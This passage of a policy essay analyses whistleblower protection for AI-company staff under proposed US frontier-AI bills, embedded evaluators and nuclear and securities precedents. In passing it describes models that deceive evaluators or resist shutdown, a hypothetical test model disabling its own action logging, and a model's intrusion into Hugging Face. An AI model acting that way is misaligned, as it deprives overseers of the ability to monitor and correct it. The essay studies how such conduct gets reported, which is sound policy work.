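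The discretion is practical because millions of people use these models, and a duty to review every message could overwhelm an office with no budget of its own. But the rule is weakest when a company conceals an incident. An employee's report matters most then because it may be the only one, yet nobody has to read it, whereas the Under Secretary must read a company's account of any incident it reports. Congress could require the Under Secretary to review reports from people who identify themselves as current or former workers at a developer, which would be a much smaller task.

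A report that the Under Secretary ignored would also be missing from the annual report to Congress, which covers only incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed. State attorneys general might still see it, because they could opt in to receive reports sent through the channel, and the bill does not limit this to developers' reports. An attorney general who read the engineer's account could sue the company even if the Under Secretary had done nothing.

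This channel, like the draft's, accepts reports only about critical safety incidents. The bill also allows reports about catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, but only large developers may submit them, so an engineer who thought her company's quarterly summary was misleading could not use that mechanism to correct it.

The channel also does not guarantee anonymity. The Under Secretary must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, but the bill does not say that an employee may withhold her name or that officials must keep her identity from her employer. The bill exempts the IVOs' assessment material from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request government records, but it does not exempt reports sent through the channel. That law's general exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy would probably protect much of an employee's report,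 but she could not be certain of that when she sent it.

The emergency power creates a more serious risk. Suppose an engineer reports that her company has lost control of a model, and the Secretary suspends the model because of her report. The company may ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must give it "all information on which the Secretary relied." The bill has no exception for confidential sources, so the company could receive her report, and the bill would give her no claim if the company then dismissed her. The company needs to know the case against it, but Congress could let the hearing officer withhold a source's identity or give the company a summary.

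If the Under Secretary did read an employee's report, the next step would depend on the company's tier. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a special assessment of a very large developer, for example after an incident. It gives no similar power over smaller developers and no general power to subpoena documents or witnesses. If the report concerned a smaller developer, the documents the employee supplied might be most of what the office had, at least until the Attorney General sued.

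### Staff whom auditors interview

Auditors would question employees at both of the higher tiers. Large developers must give their yearly compliance auditor access to "personnel", and very large developers must do the same for their IVO. If a company punished an employee for a truthful answer, she would have had an uncertain claim under section 113 of the draft, which the FRONTIER Act omits.

The compliance audit would also give the developer an early look at what its staff had said. The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish it and send it to the government, and may redact it first. The report must explain how the developer departed from its framework and what information the auditor reviewed. From those details, managers of a small safety team might easily work out who had told the auditor about a skipped test. The bill lets the developer restrict the auditor's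 note-taking and copying, but it does not require that interviews be private or that interviewees' names be kept from their employer.

IVOs send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a very large developer could not edit the government's copy. If new information leads an IVO to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, or that a company's statement about its corrective work is materially misleading, it must report this to the Under Secretary within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

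An employee at one of the largest companies might therefore achieve more by talking to the IVO than by using the government's channel. If she persuaded the IVO, it would have to report, while the Under Secretary could leave a message from the public unread. But the IVO's report would also go to her employer, and the bill does not require the IVO to protect her identity.

### Whether state whistleblower rules would survive

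Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses and people that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchase and use of AI. Neither the list of preempted areas nor the list of exceptions mentions whistleblowers.

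The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. According to FPF, SB 315 has similar protection, and both laws require developers to notify covered employees of their rights and give them a way to report anonymously within the company. FPF mentions no whistleblower provision in the RAISE Act. Employees in New York would rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which already protects reports of danger and which section 9 would not affect.

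The retaliation bans in SB 53 and SB 315 would probably survive. Section 9 defines the transparency area as disclosure "by a developer", and incident reporting as reporting by a developer to a government body. An engineer who goes to California's attorney general against her employer's wishes is not disclosing on the developer's behalf. A law that bars the company from firing her for this does not require it to publish a framework, hire an auditor or report an incident.

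A company could reply that the summary describes the clause as aimed at these statutes and exempts no part of them. It could add that the exception for general laws does not apply, because SB 53's protections specifically target frontier developers. But the summary also says that the preemption matches "the governance functions the Act occupies". Protecting whistleblowers was no longer one of those functions after the sponsors removed section 113, which makes it easier to argue that state protection survives.

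Some of SB 53's supporting rules are more vulnerable. When an employee reports through the internal process, a large developer must send that employee monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. A company could argue that these updates are disclosures by a developer to another person about how it manages catastrophic risk, which is close to the wording of section 9. The duty to notify employees of their rights is safer because it concerns employment law rather than the company's handling of risk.

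SB 53 could also lose some of its value indirectly, because employees would have fewer breaches of it to report if its transparency and incident-reporting duties became unenforceable. The loss would be small in California, where the general statute would protect reports about the federal duties that replaced SB 53's. Illinois employees would depend on their own state's general law.

The word "new" in section 9 adds to the uncertainty. King describes the bill as displacing new state laws, which could mean that all of SB 53 would remain in force. But the summary's list of targets suggests that "new" means additional to the federal requirements, regardless of when the state law was passed. The ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which supports that interpretation.

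The June draft posed a greater threat to state whistleblower protection. Its section 121, quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, would have imposed a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. An employee could have argued that a ban on retaliation regulates employment rather than development. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and listed whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. It promised to preserve labour protections that apply generally, but SB 53's protections do not apply generally.

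| State protection | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| General whistleblower laws, such as California's and New York's | Survive | Survive |
| Bans on retaliation in SB 53 and SB 315 | At serious risk for three years | Probably survive |
| SB 53's monthly updates to the employee | At serious risk for three years | At risk permanently |
| Federal protection in their place | Section 113 | None |

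The FRONTIER Act is therefore less likely than the draft to take away SB 53's protection for warnings of danger. But if a court interpreted section 9 broadly enough to do so, employees would have no federal substitute, and state protection would not return after three years. Congress could prevent this by adding anti-retaliation laws to the list of exceptions.

### The incident-reporting bill of 25 June

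After the draft but before the FRONTIER Act, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report dangerous behaviour, security breaches and certain dangerous capabilities. Moran said the bill would ensure that the government "has the information needed to act quickly" when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

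The duty covers more than the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents. A developer would have to report a model that tries to deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown, one that could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, and one that shows without prompting that it can speed up AI research in ways with serious security implications. It would also have to report a near miss that luck, rather than its own safeguards, kept from becoming a serious incident.

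Only developers would report under the bill, which gives employees no reporting channel and no protection from retaliation. It does give the Secretary investigative powers that the FRONTIER Act lacks, including the power to subpoena witnesses and records, and it provides for fines of up to $2 million a day. An employee's tip could be very useful to an official with those powers, but the employee would have to find that official herself and risk dismissal.

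One clause could even weaken an employee's position in court. To encourage candour, the bill bars the use of a developer's report, and of any material created solely to prepare it, as evidence in civil actions against that developer. Suppose an engineer objects in writing that a draft report understates an incident, and the company submits the report anyway and dismisses her. If she sued under state law, the company could argue that her memo was part of preparing the report and therefore inadmissible. The bill allows reports to be used to enforce its own requirements, but a suit over her dismissal would not be enforcing them. A short exception for retaliation claims would solve the problem without exposing the rest of the report.

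An engineer's own records of an incident might support a case against the company even if the company's own report could not, as is also true under the draft's limit on information given to CAISI. That gives the company more reason to fear her, but the bill gives her no protection.

The bill is H.R. 9477. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no amendments.

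### The supporters' case and the bill's progress

Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models while giving companies "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. King calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI. He argues that the bill can adapt as models change because it leaves technical methods to licensed IVOs instead of writing them into law. The tiers reserve the most expensive scrutiny for the companies that pose the greatest risk.

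He also credits the sponsors with responding to criticism. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption, and the new bill's preemption clause is narrower. King reports that Charlie Bullock, who had opposed passing the draft as written, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock had described the draft's weak whistleblower protection as a serious defect, and the new bill has no whistleblower protection at all. His praise makes sense if he cares more about the narrower preemption and stronger oversight than about whistleblower protection, but it does not address his earlier objection.

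King's argument for private verification depends on IVOs doing rigorous work. He expects them to compete on reputation and fear losing their licences. But a developer chooses its own IVO, and some developers may prefer a lenient one. Lawsuits would do little to deter careless work, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The threat of losing a licence works only if the Under Secretary learns that an assessment was poor. The engineers who watched the IVO work would often be the first to know, so their lack of protection is a weakness in the system King supports.

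He proposes letting the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, and putting a company in the top tier if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. He does not propose whistleblower protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants changes. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) treats the bill as progress but not as ready to pass.

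The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, all of whom had backed the June draft. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's introduction and referral on 23 July, and no amendment to add whistleblower protection. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill from that group had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

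## Proposals from outside Congress in 2026

By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026), the advocacy group that wanted changes to the FRONTIER Act. These companies know more than most lawmakers about how frontier models work, but they would also have to obey any law Congress passed. OpenAI asked for whistleblower protection in a single sentence. Anthropic has focused on outside evaluators who work in a company's offices, another source of inside information.

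### OpenAI's one-sentence provision

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that Congress turn the common requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into a federal law, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Developers would assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and large developers would also hire an outside auditor each year. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

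The blueprint lists whistleblower protection among its minimum requirements. The protection would cover employees who report "credible concerns" about severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents or violations of law. They could report to company leadership, regulators or "other appropriate authorities". This is broader than section 113 of the June House draft because it clearly includes dangers that break no law. But the blueprint's sentence mentions only employees, not contractors, and does not specify a remedy or a burden of proof. It also does not mention nondisclosure agreements, an issue on which OpenAI itself had to back down in 2024.

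The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision commentary with the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk" and that the other three categories are also too imprecise for a retaliation case. The evaluation and liability provisions also depend on the term "severe risk".

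Suppose an engineer is testing her company's unreleased coding model. In three runs out of a thousand, the model switches off the software that records its actions. This has harmed nobody and broken no law. She wants to tell CAISI, but first tries to work out whether the law would protect her.

The blueprint lists loss of control as a severe risk only in scenarios that "could result in catastrophic outcomes", and the engineer's manager thinks three runs in a thousand fall far short of that. The duty to report critical safety incidents covers deployed models, and this one is still in testing. The problem might be a "safety failure", but the blueprint does not define the term. She would find out whether her report was protected only from a judge, after she had made it and lost her job. A cautious engineer might therefore keep quiet even if the judge would have sided with her.

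A precise definition would not necessarily help a whistleblower. If Congress defined a severe risk as one that threatens more than 50 lives, she could more easily predict whether she was protected, but she might not be. The danger standard in Grassley's bill also leaves room for argument, but its reasonable-belief test could protect her even if she misjudged the danger. The word "credible" in OpenAI's version might protect her in the same way, or it might require her to prove that her concern was sound. Congress could combine the two approaches by listing a few events that always qualify, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, and applying the danger standard with a reasonable-belief test to everything else.

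Khan calls the whistleblower provision one of the easiest in the blueprint to legislate, since Congress could fill the gap by copying from Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank or SB 53. She worries more that Congress could preempt state law quickly, while CAISI might need years to develop the evaluation methods on which the federal rules depend. If the preemption reached SB 53's whistleblower section, California employees could lose a defined protection and be left with an undefined one.

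OpenAI argues that the most important frontier risks are national or international, that a single framework would give companies certainty, and that elected governments should decide the pace of AI development rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group". It opposes giving CAISI a veto because it does not want a single gatekeeper, and it wants the agency to build expertise before taking on more duties. Khan accepts that avoiding a government censor is a legitimate aim, but says losing the only hard stop is a real drawback for safety.

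These positions also suit OpenAI. Preemption would spare it from following several state laws, and an evaluator without a veto could not delay its products. Whistleblower protection, however, would expose the company to claims from its own staff. OpenAI deserves some credit for including it, although the sentence is too general to commit the company to much.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published an Advanced AI Framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay, argued that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions normally move. According to Khan, the framework proposed a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed.

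Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

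Safety advocates strongly criticized the bill, partly because the FRONTIER Act was stricter. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the House bill would license them. Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public.

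Hashim's account of the bill's strengths and weaknesses does not mention a whistleblower clause, so the bill probably has none.

The omission would matter a good deal under this design because Commerce would need evidence that could persuade a sceptical judge, and the developer's engineers would often be the best witnesses. If an employee reported that an evaluator had done careless work, Commerce would have no licence to revoke. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would preempt SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, so it raises the same doubt about whether SB 53's ban on retaliation would survive.

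Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas in legislative language and that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The absence of a clause is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic opposes it. Mowshowitz replies that the omissions are important because lawmakers treat a circulated bill as a statement of what a company will accept. Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

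The high bar for blocking a model benefits Anthropic commercially, but the company also has a better reason to want it. In June the government had used export controls to restrict one of Anthropic's models, and ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Court review would protect any developer from arbitrary treatment. Hashim thinks Anthropic let its fear of such treatment outweigh its concern about safety.

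### Amodei's outline of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which offers "an early outline" of legislation built on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI and govern how fast the most capable models advance. The five principles do not include protection for employees who raise concerns, but a bill based on the outline could add it.

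An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. The idea comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay in which Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing so quickly since about the summer that companies needed to slow down and let risk prevention catch up. Because a promise to slow down means little unless someone can check it, evaluators would verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess how the company trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's own employees.

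The case for having someone inside an AI company rests partly on the limits of testing finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final version could not have caught problems such as the OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from unreleased models that a company uses internally. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has a stake, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound and applies equally to whistleblowers.

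Anthropic began the practice before a law required it. It announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September and gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access in October. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

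Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's decision to propose legislation partly answers that objection. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that the proposal may get a better hearing in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

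### How evaluators compare with whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers can both reveal what a company leaves out of its official reports. They differ in how they get the information and in what the company can do to stop them.

| | Embedded evaluator | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Models in training, internal decisions and staff, within the access the company grants | Whatever their job shows them, sometimes over several years |
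| Whom they answer to | Their own organisation, under its agreement with the company | Their employer, even while they report to an agency |
| How the company can remove them | End or narrow the agreement | Dismiss them or move them to other work |
| How the company can obstruct them | Redact findings, limit access | Enforce nondisclosure agreements, discredit them |
| Main legal protection today | Their contract | State law and a few federal statutes on other subjects |

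An evaluator can look for problems systematically. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. A whistleblower usually knows one part of the company well and may not know whether a worrying result is typical, but she was there when it happened. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so they cannot attend every meeting or read every message. They may never ask about a test that a manager quietly cancelled before they arrived.

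The evaluator's independence depends on terms the company helps to set. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund them or what information they should receive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. An evaluator that relied on such money would have a reason to avoid offending the company that provided it.

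The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank cannot remove her. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and quotes its admission that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism dates from September, before METR's team had started, and offers little evidence about the quality of its work. But it is clearly right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority under the voluntary arrangement. A law requiring access could fix this, which is a good argument for including evaluators in legislation, as Amodei now suggests.

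METR's first results show how obstruction can work even when both sides cooperate. Anthropic can redact METR's reports, but it cannot veto them, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state that redactions had been made, but readers cannot judge whether the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

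Under Grassley's bill, a whistleblower could take the same evidence to a federal agency without the company redacting it first. The agency could learn more from her than from METR, though the public might learn less.

Retaliation against an evaluator also differs from retaliation against an employee. If a dismissed engineer has a claim, the company must answer it before the Department of Labor or a court. An evaluator whose contract isn't renewed would probably have no claim, like an IVO under the June draft, because the company has dismissed nobody. The evaluator's staff keep their jobs, at least for a while, so they are freer to speak than an employee whose salary and shares are at risk. But the next evaluator will know why the last one left, and may be less willing to speak as a result.

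Evaluators also rely on employees as one of their main sources of information. An engineer who told METR that her team had skipped a safety test would be no more certain of protection than one who told an IVO under the House proposals.

Congress could solve much of this in the law that creates the evaluators. It could treat truthful statements to an embedded evaluator as protected disclosures, and let evaluators give unredacted findings to the oversight body in confidence. It could also require a company to tell the oversight body when it ends an evaluator's access, and why. The oversight body could then ask the departing evaluator for its own account.

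## What nuclear and securities regulators show

Nuclear power and the securities markets each have a regulator that can demand records and punish companies, and laws that protect the people who talk to it. Congress first protected nuclear workers in 1978 and passed the main securities protections in 2002 and 2010, so both systems have a long record. One large difference is that nuclear whistleblowers receive no reward, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays some of its informants millions of dollars.

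### One dismissal, two agencies

Suppose a nuclear plant dismisses a technician after she tells her supervisor that the crew skipped a valve test. She can take her case to two agencies with different powers.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, the 1974 law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lets the Department of Labor order a nuclear plant to reinstate a fired whistleblower with back pay if she complains within 180 days. The department has 30 days to investigate and 90 days to issue an order, according to the text in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. She can go to federal court after a year, which suggests that Congress did not expect the department always to meet those deadlines.

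The NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (2011), forbids licence holders, licence applicants and their contractors to retaliate against workers for anything that section 211 protects. If they do, the NRC can impose a fine, suspend or revoke a licence, or refer the case to the Department of Justice for prosecution. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* explains that the NRC cannot give the technician her job or her lost pay. If she goes only to the NRC and lets the 180 days pass, she may have no remedy of her own, even if her employer is fined.

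Section 211 treats the skipped valve test separately from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Department of Labor decides that the plant did not retaliate, the NRC may not consider that decision when it judges whether a hazard exists. The technician could be right about the valve even if the plant dismissed her for chronic lateness.

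The Department of Labor must notify the NRC of every complaint, a requirement that Grassley's AI bill and the June House draft both left out. OSHA tells its investigators to coordinate with the NRC when a worker has complained to both, because the two complaints "inevitably cover the same issues". The worker may still have to give the same account to each agency, and the agencies may reach different conclusions.

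Section 211 mainly addresses violations and legal proceedings, but it also protects "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear safety laws. The Department of Labor and the courts have read those words to protect workers who report safety hazards that break no rule. A worker needs only a reasonable belief and does not have to cite a regulation. Reports made as an ordinary part of the job are also protected. Workers may report to their employer, the NRC, Congress and, in some circumstances, the news media. The law has also protected a worker who told a private company about a hazard when that company passed the information to federal regulators.

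Some decisions protect workers only if their concerns relate to nuclear safety "definitively and specifically". OSHA gives the example of a janitor who refuses to enter parts of a plant and will say only that "it just isn't safe". The employer cannot investigate a warning that vague, so the law probably does not protect the janitor. It also does not protect a worker who deliberately causes a violation without the employer's direction.

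The regulator's own staff have the weakest protection. Section 211 prohibits the NRC and the Department of Energy from retaliating, but the courts and the Labor Department's review board have held that workers cannot bring claims against either agency because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the government without its consent. OSHA must dismiss those complaints and can only refer the worker elsewhere.

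### Millstone

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, workers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, raised many safety concerns, and neither the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, nor the NRC handled them well. Northeast Utilities ran the plant's three reactors through a subsidiary. The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, according to its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), and took the number as a sign that the company's internal channels were not working.

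The company's own studies had described the same problem since 1991, and a review it completed in January 1996 found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them. Little had changed, even though the NRC had confirmed many of the workers' allegations, cited the company for violations, and fined it three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who spoke up.

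In December 1995 the NRC set up a review group to examine how the company and the NRC's own staff had treated the workers. The group criticized the agency in its findings, which the NRC (1996) published the following October. Some problems seemed to stem from a belief among staff that allegations were "a necessary burden which detracted from more important responsibilities". Staff had reacted too weakly to claims of retaliation, their enforcement was unclear, and their dealings with the Department of Labor were cumbersome. The group thought the same faults might exist in the NRC's work at other plants.

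It also found that the vast majority of the concerns had little safety significance. Many involved potentially important lapses in procedure or quality assurance, and a few proved significant for safety. This helps to explain the staff's attitude, though it doesn't excuse it, because an official who reads dozens of minor complaints a year about one plant will find it harder to recognise a serious one.

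On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. According to the NRC, all three Millstone reactors were already shut, one since November 1995 and the others since early 1996, and none could restart without the Commission's specific authorisation. The order made the plan a condition of restarting any of them, so the company had to change how it treated workers before it could sell electricity from the plant again.

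The order also required the company to hire an outside firm as an overseer. The company would choose the firm, but the NRC had to approve both the firm and its oversight plan. Nobody on the firm's team could have been previously involved directly in the work it would oversee. The firm would report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once every three months. If a worker brought the firm a safety concern and did not want to go to the company or the NRC, the firm had to pass the concern to the NRC and limit who learned the worker's name.

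The company hired Little Harbor Consultants under a contract that barred the firm from any other work for Northeast Utilities until a year after the oversight ended, so that it would not write favorable reports in the hope of future business. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, judged the firm's work suitably independent and critical. By then the company had proposed changing the contract so that it could keep Little Harbor on for periodic reviews. The NRC's staff did not object.

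In December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, a record at the time. It is easy to take this as a penalty for retaliation, but the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) divides the sum differently:

| Violations | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inadequate engineering | $500,000 |
| Failure to correct known problems | $1,000,000 |
| Breaches of the plant's technical specifications | $500,000 |
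| Failures in quality assurance | $100,000 |

The advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) wrote that the safety problems accumulated because workers feared retaliation. The NRC was more cautious, writing in its order that "some employees" appeared to have been reluctant to identify problems. Nearly half of the fine, however, was for failing to correct problems, many of which the company's own staff had already identified. Better protection might have brought more reports, but managers were also failing to act on the reports they had.

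The shutdown hurt the company far more than the fine did. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, repair costs and lost revenue from the idle reactors nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities. The NRC said it might have set a higher fine if the reactors had been running.

Retaliation continued even under this pressure. In 1997 two contract workers at Millstone lost their jobs after questioning the manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. The NRC, the company and Little Harbor each investigated and concluded that the workers had lost their jobs after raising the concerns. In March 1999 the NRC proposed an $88,000 fine for discrimination (NRC, 1999), about one twenty-fourth of the penalty for the engineering and management failures. This was well over a year after the workers lost their jobs and nine months after the Commission had authorised one reactor to restart.

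In January 1999, the NRC's staff recommended ending the outside oversight. Travers cited good results from employee surveys, a company programme that investigated concerns promptly, and a substantial fall in allegations to the NRC over the previous four to five months. The improvement may have been real, but throughout this period the company still wanted to restart a second reactor and knew the NRC was watching.

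### Recent figures from nuclear power

After Millstone, the NRC (1997) looked more closely at allegations from four other plants, and its staff proposed using the number of allegations as one sign of whether workers felt free to speak. The agency still uses the number this way, comparing allegations from people who work at each site with the median for all operating sites and allowing for the size of the workforce. In 2024 the median was three, so a site with two reactors would normally get a closer look if it had more than nine allegations, three times the median.

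Two sites passed the threshold that year, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Saint Lucie in Florida, one of the four plants the NRC had examined in 1997, went from 4 allegations to 20. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in its operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. Quad Cities in Illinois went from 3 allegations to 11, but inspectors interviewed 179 people there and found that workers were comfortable raising concerns. A jump in allegations can thus mean that workers no longer trust their managers, or only that they have more to report, and the NRC had to interview workers to find out which.

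Saint Lucie improved afterwards by the available measures. An inspection in March 2025 found no new problems with its safety culture. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts allegations from all outside sources, shows 21 for the plant in 2024 and 3 in 2025. Millstone had between 1 and 3 a year from 2022 to 2025. Low numbers are reassuring only if workers with concerns are willing to report them.

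The NRC received 261 allegations nationwide in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. It substantiated 18 percent of the concerns about reactors and 39 percent of those about materials licensees, such as fuel factories and hospitals that use radioactive sources, although some of the materials cases were still open. The five-year averages were about 22 and 47 percent. Some of the remaining concerns may still have been true. For example, the NRC could not evaluate an anonymous report about Quad Cities because it was too vague.

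Retaliation was the largest category of concern. Only 41 percent of the retaliation concerns about reactors came with enough facts to justify going further. The worker had to describe a protected report, a later punishment and some reason to connect them. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concern from 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open, so the final number may be higher. Of the closed cases with sufficient facts, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation but before it reached a conclusion. The NRC does not give the workers' reasons. Some may have found new jobs or settled, and others may have given up.

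Mediation is quicker than an investigation, but it sacrifices the public's interest in a finding on whether the company retaliated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offered mediation in 18 retaliation cases in 2024, and the parties accepted in eight. If they settle, the worker can receive money or a job that the NRC could not have ordered, but the agency drops its investigation. The company then avoids a penalty for retaliation, and its other employees may never learn whether it broke the law.

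The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* records 23 new retaliation investigations in the year to September 2025, up from 10 three years earlier. That is still little more than half the pre-pandemic average of 40, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026). Investigators closed 25 retaliation cases during the year, but the report does not give the number in which they found retaliation. Morgan Lewis notes that earlier editions gave the number of investigations that substantiated wrongdoing. None of the five investigations the report highlights as significant was about retaliation. It is therefore hard to judge how often the NRC's ban on retaliation leads to a penalty.

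### Paying for information about securities fraud

Congress took a different approach to financial misconduct after the 2008 crisis by requiring the SEC to pay whistleblowers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the programme, which the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower runs. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of what the SEC collects, and it comes from a fund financed by the penalties that violators pay.

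If a company pays $10 million because of a tip, the whistleblower can receive between $1 million and $3 million. Under the current rules, she would probably receive $3 million. The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should receive the maximum percentage when it expects the award to be no more than $5 million and she has done nothing that counts against her, such as taking part in the fraud.

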